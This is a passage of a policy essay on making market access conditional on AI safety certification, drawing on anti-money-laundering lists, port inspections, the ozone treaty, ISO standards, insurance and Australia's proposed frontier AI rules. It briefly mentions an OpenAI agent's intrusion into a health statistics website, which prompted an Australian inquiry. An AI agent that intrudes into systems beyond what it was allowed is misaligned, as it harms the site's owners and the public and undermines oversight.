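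### What a holdout would face

Suppose a country with several AI developers refuses to join. Its developers could still train models and sell them at home, but certified countries would not buy them. A local carmaker that had used one of those models to design its brakes might be unable to sell its cars in certified countries either. The country's data centres would have trouble replacing their chips.

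A state that joined would regain access to the markets but might not regain access to chips, because the proposal makes certification necessary but not sufficient for chip exports. This matters most for China. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that American, Japanese and Dutch export controls already kept certain AI chips from China for other reasons. If China expected to be denied those chips even after accepting an international audit, the chip restrictions would give it little reason to join.

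The licensing law would apply to any company based in a certified country, whether or not the company approved. The company could move to an uncertified country, but it would then lose its foreign customers and perhaps its supply of chips.

A careful developer in a holdout country would be in the worst position. It could not obtain a certificate on its own, however good its tests, so it would lose the same markets as a reckless competitor in the same country. That would give it a reason to lobby its government to join, which would help the scheme. But it would also remove one of its reasons for being careful, since extra testing would not win it any foreign customers.

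### The money-laundering lists

Trager and colleagues borrow from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that writes standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its standards are not legally binding, but since 2010 it has regularly published lists of countries with serious weaknesses in preventing these crimes. It asks governments to take protective measures against countries on the "black" list. The "grey" list carries no sanction, but banks consult it.

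In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse compared how soon listed and unlisted countries brought their criminal law on terrorist financing up to FATF's standard, and also interviewed people involved. Listed countries acted sooner, especially if they depended heavily on international finance. Morse argues that this is because foreign banks become warier of a listed country, and its own banks then press the government for new laws. A careful AI developer in a holdout country might press its government in a similar way.

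A 2021 study for the International Monetary Fund by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold used data on 89 emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017 and estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Countries aren't listed at random, and one with weak financial supervision may be losing investors anyway. Kida and Paetzold tried to correct for such differences, but no correction can remove them completely.

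Formal compliance with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% of countries in 2012 to 76% in 2022, according to FATF's own figures, which Trager and colleagues cite. In the same report, FATF acknowledged that many countries still struggled to use their new laws, for example to prosecute large cross-border cases. An AI auditor could meet the same problem in a country that had passed a law requiring model testing but had too few staff to enforce it.

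FATF has also been more lenient with the most powerful countries. In 2016 its evaluators gave the United States their lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies, but FATF never put the country on a list. Turkey and South Africa, also FATF members, spent time on the grey list. Congress later required companies to report their owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from the rule.

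### Ships that cannot hide behind a flag

Shipowners can register a vessel in a country with lax rules, much as a developer might move to an uncertified state. Ports can enforce safety standards on these ships without that country's agreement. In 1982 fourteen European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum, under which officials board foreign ships, check their condition and detain the dangerous ones. The main safety treaties require officials to give ships from countries outside the treaty "no more favourable treatment" than ships from countries in it. A ship whose flag state has stayed out of a treaty must therefore still meet the treaty's requirements to unload in Rotterdam.

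The share of inspections under the memorandum that ended in a detention fell from about 9.5% in 2000 to about 3.3% in 2010. Ships probably got safer, though new international rules and the scrapping of old vessels will have contributed. In 2008, Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff studied 4,080 Swedish inspections from 1996 to 2001 and found that, for ships inspected more than once, inspectors reported 63% fewer deficiencies at the next inspection. Some of that fall may have happened anyway, because a ship that does unusually badly at one inspection tends to do better at the next.

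Port inspectors judge the ship itself, although its flag affects how often they board it. If importing countries judged AI models the same way, a careful developer in a holdout country could pass. But the importing countries would need their own testers and access to the model, and the developer would have to reveal more to foreigners than Trager and colleagues wanted. The choice between certifying countries and certifying products is largely a choice between excluding careful developers in holdout countries and requiring this extra testing and disclosure.

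### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries outside it. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members starting in 1990 and stop exporting to them starting in 1993. The ban later extended to listed products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A country that had not joined could avoid these restrictions by showing that it met the treaty's requirements, so the treaty pressured countries to comply more than to join.

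Twenty-four countries signed the treaty at the start, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. Accounts of the negotiations suggest that the trade restrictions mattered a great deal to some exporters, including South Korea. But China and India joined only after rich countries had agreed in 1990 to pay poorer ones for the cost of switching, and chemical companies were also developing substitutes, so it is hard to say how much the restrictions contributed to the treaty's success. Trager and colleagues write that American industry supported the treaty partly because it wanted foreign competitors under the same rules.

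A developer that gives up a powerful model has no obvious substitute, so an AI scheme might need to offer a larger reward for joining. Ho and colleagues list how to attract participants as an open question for any international AI regulator. They suggest, more speculatively, that sharing access to frontier AI could help.

The ozone treaty also shows how hard it is to extend trade bans through supply chains. Members were supposed to consider banning goods that non-members had made with ozone-depleting chemicals but that no longer contained any, such as electronics cleaned with a solvent. In 1993 they decided this was not feasible. A ban on goods made with uncertified AI would be at least as hard to apply, because a customs officer can't tell from a set of brakes which model an engineer used to help design them.

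### Factories, insurers and government contracts

Private buyers can set conditions without a treaty. In 1999 Ford and General Motors told suppliers to get their factories certified under ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart of the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001. A supplier could lawfully refuse and look for other customers.

In *Racing to the Bottom?* (2006), Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski tested whether trade spreads the ISO 14001 standard. Using data on 108 countries from 1996 to 2002, they found that a country's companies were more likely to adopt it if the country's main export markets had already done so. How much a country traded mattered less than whom it traded with. A developer that sells mostly to certified banks in Frankfurt would therefore feel more pressure to get certified than one whose customers don't ask for certification.

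The number of certificates does not measure pollution, but another study by the same researchers, covering more than 3,000 American facilities, found that certified plants cut their emissions more than uncertified ones. The result supports certification, though plants already planning to cut emissions may have been more eager to apply.

Insurers have a financial interest in finding out which precautions work. American insurers helped fund the early testing of electrical equipment at what became Underwriters Laboratories, founded in 1894 after electric lighting started causing fires. In July 2025 a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company announced a similar scheme for AI agents, which combines a standard, audits against it, and insurance for companies that pass.

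An insurance discount would persuade a holdout if it exceeded the cost of the audit. Suppose, using invented figures, that a business deploying an AI agent has a 1% chance each year of a $500 million loss, so an insurer must charge at least $5 million a year. If passing an audit halves the risk, the fair price falls to $2.5 million, and the business gains from any yearly audit that costs less than the $2.5 million it saves. The discount depends on evidence that audited systems cause fewer losses, and insurers have little claims history for AI.

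In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies. In October it had reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering setting aside investors' money for possible legal settlements, and that OpenAI had cover for AI risks of up to $300 million, although one source put the amount much lower. An insurer whose cover stops at $300 million has no reason to reward a precaution that matters only for a $10 billion catastrophe. Insurers are therefore better suited to press for precautions against ordinary failures than against the dangers that most worry frontier evaluators.

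Governments are large customers too. A company that wants to run cloud services for American federal agencies generally needs authorisation under FedRAMP, a programme that relies on accredited outside assessors to check the company's security. No law obliges cloud companies to apply, but the federal market is big enough that most large providers have. A government could add a safety evaluation to such a programme without regulating companies that sell only to the public.

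A government can also use its purchasing power to require something other than safety certification. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met the administration's principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers that want to sell to the government have to meet whatever conditions it sets, and those conditions may change with the next election.

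### The middle powers and Australia

Governments have moved towards testing since 2023, but none has adopted anything like Trager and colleagues' import ban. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which more than 20 leaders endorsed in September, doesn't mention keeping untested models out of any market. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls the statement "just a call to action", but says it may be a sign that these countries are starting to build the means to coordinate.

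A group of countries can hardly require developers to pass the same test until it has one, and the Paris call in November did some of the groundwork. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), Canada, France, the Netherlands, Norway, Finland and Bahrain signed it alongside several AI companies. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings in a standard format.

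LaForge and Orr (2026) argue in *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa, together with EU members, should open their combined markets only to companies that accept pre-release testing and independent audits. They want a shared agenda ready for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

Pooling markets makes sense because much of the cost of an evaluation is the same however many countries accept it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a thorough evaluation costs a developer $300 million, including the delay, and that the developer earns $150 million from each of six countries. If only one country requires the test, the developer does better by leaving that country. If all six require the same test, it has $900 million at stake and will probably comply. But if each requires its own version, the total cost is $1.8 billion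 and the developer does better by leaving all six. The countries therefore need to recognize each other's evaluations before their combined size gives them much leverage.

Australia has gone furthest by itself. On 10 November 2026, after the inquiry into the OpenAI agent's intrusion into a health statistics website, the government announced compulsory safety rules for frontier developers. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* quotes ministers as saying that the rules will apply to all such companies that "wish to operate in Australia". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties:

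- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of models;
- notify the government rapidly of incidents;
- maintain and publish a safety and security framework;
- adapt as standards and rules change.

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) reports that the government also accepted a recommendation to reform the criminal law so that it could punish egregious non-compliance.

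A developer could avoid the duties by staying out of Australia, which makes the plan a form of conditional access. It isn't full certification, because the government has announced no pass mark and the penalties it has described are for breaking the rules, not for poor test results. Piper Alderman notes that the government has not yet defined a frontier AI company, a serious risk or the scope of an evaluation. Parliament would also have to decide whether a company "operates" in Australia if Australians merely use its website. Legislation is expected to reach parliament in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*.

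A parliamentary committee has since suggested how a foreign developer might comply. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that the committee's final report envisages evaluators with "employee-like access" to developers. Developers that train their models abroad could meet the requirements through the network of AI safety institutes. OpenAI would then not need a separate Australian evaluation, provided that an institute elsewhere had done an adequate one and would share the results.

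### When the holdout can retaliate

Conditional access works badly against a holdout that controls something the other side needs. Trager and colleagues wrote when the United States looked like a probable founder of the scheme, able to withhold American-designed chips from those who stayed out. In 2026 the American government is the most prominent opponent of international AI regulation, so the chip restrictions would favour the holdout, because Australia can't threaten to cut off America's supply.

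The United States has already used trade pressure against foreign rules it dislikes. In June 2025 Canada cancelled a tax on large technology companies two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* argues that the United States also used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain. The paper estimates that the United States and China together hold around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity.

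A country that shut out leading models would also hurt itself. A guest on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit, described shutting out American models as part of a bad outcome in which middle powers end up as fairly useless allies. The guest would prefer them to become indispensable suppliers to the American AI industry. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* quotes an unnamed policy adviser who thought nothing would happen if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development, because Canada lacked bargaining power. The adviser saw this as a reason to build a coalition of middle powers.

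One reply is that developers and their governments don't have the same interests. Forethought, a research organisation, points out that a bigger market brings AI companies more customers and higher prices. A company spending billions on data centres may prefer an extra evaluation to losing the Japanese and German markets, whatever the US government's view of evaluators. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris call. A policy advocate told BetaKit that a number of people working at American developers wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate".

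Middle powers have some supplies of their own that they could withhold. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for research proposals, mentions their roles in the chip supply chain. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands signed both the September statement and the Paris call. But those machines contain American parts, so a Dutch export ban would invite a quick response from the United States.

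The outcome would probably depend on how demanding the condition was. American developers already accept some outside testing, and Washington would have little reason to fight a coalition that wanted to see the results or to be told promptly about incidents. But if the coalition wanted developers to hold back a finished model for three months while Chinese competitors carried on, they could expect their government to help them refuse.

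### Models that anyone can download

Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further to deal with it. A model's weights can cross a border in an ordinary download. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The order affected DeepSeek's app and website, but Italians could still download its models' weights from elsewhere and run them on their own machines.

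Even a web service is hard to block completely. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the month when ChatGPT was blocked in Italy by tracking thousands of programmers on the software site GitHub. The output of those in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Internet data showed increased use of tools for getting around blocks, which may explain the recovery.

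A government can still regulate people and companies within its reach. It can forbid cloud providers to host an uncertified model, refuse contracts to firms that use one, and let insurers exclude losses from its use. Most hospitals and banks would comply, since they have lawyers and would have something to lose by refusing. A public testing body needs no permission from the developer to run a downloadable model, so the government can also use its own tests to decide whether domestic companies may use that model.

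Conditional access reduces the lawful income a developer can expect if it skips certification. It would not stop a criminal from downloading a model to write malicious code, or someone in another country from using it to attack Australia. If the main danger is misuse by people who ignore the law, the model has to be restricted before its weights are public, and only the developer or its own government can do that.

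### Trade law and the shrimp case

Trager and colleagues think the import restrictions they propose could survive a challenge at the World Trade Organization, whose rules allow exceptions for safety and national security. A panel would weigh the importance of the aim, how much the ban contributed to it, how much trade it blocked, and whether a less restrictive measure was reasonably available. They expect a ban based on agreed international standards to pass if it reduces the risk.

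A 1998 case suggests that the part about certifying countries is more vulnerable. American law barred shrimp from countries that the United States had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. The Appellate Body accepted that protecting turtles was a legitimate reason to restrict trade, but ruled that the United States had applied the law arbitrarily and unjustifiably. Among other faults, American officials turned away shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if the boats came from an uncertified country.

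A careful developer in a holdout state would be in the same position. The United States solved this by admitting shrimp caught safely by boats from uncertified countries, and by certifying countries whose methods differed from American ones but worked about as well. Malaysia challenged the revised system and lost in 2001. An AI scheme could copy both changes by letting individual developers qualify through an independent evaluation and by accepting other tests of equal quality.

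That would weaken the pressure on governments, since their best companies could get certified without them. It would also require the outside access to developers that the original proposal tried to avoid. But a country that restricted only untested models would have a better and fairer legal case than one that punished every developer in an uncertified state.

### Compliance without acceptance

Market pressure makes refusing certification expensive, but it doesn't show that the certifier deserves deference. A holdout that gets certified to keep its customers may still think the certifier has no right to judge it. If Carlos's supply contract with Ford required certification, he would have a reason to certify his factory even if he thought the standard was worthless.

 

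Such a supplier's conduct after the audit matters more to the public than his beliefs. He might run the factory by the new procedures every day, or follow them only when the auditor makes his annual visit. Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor examined this difference in a 2006 study of 172 Chinese companies certified under ISO 9000, the quality management standard. Companies used the standard more thoroughly in their daily work when customers cared about it and checked on them. When customers wanted only the certificate, companies were more likely to treat the standard as a formality.

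A reluctant AI developer has more room for this kind of compliance. It could give evaluators the minimum time, answer only the questions they ask, and not mention a worrying result from its own tests. A buyer can address some of this by specifying in the contract how long evaluators get, which internal records they see, and what the developer must disclose without being asked. Unannounced checks after release would also help, as they do with ships.

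A condition can also be justified without the developer's acceptance. If Australia has good grounds to think that an untested model endangers Australians, it can refuse entry without the developer's agreement, just as a port can turn away a ship with a cracked hull even if the owner disputes the damage. But the test Australia requires must detect the danger. If it doesn't, a developer excluded for failing it would have a fair complaint, however large the Australian market is, and a developer that complied only for the money would have good reason to stop testing once Australia stopped requiring it.
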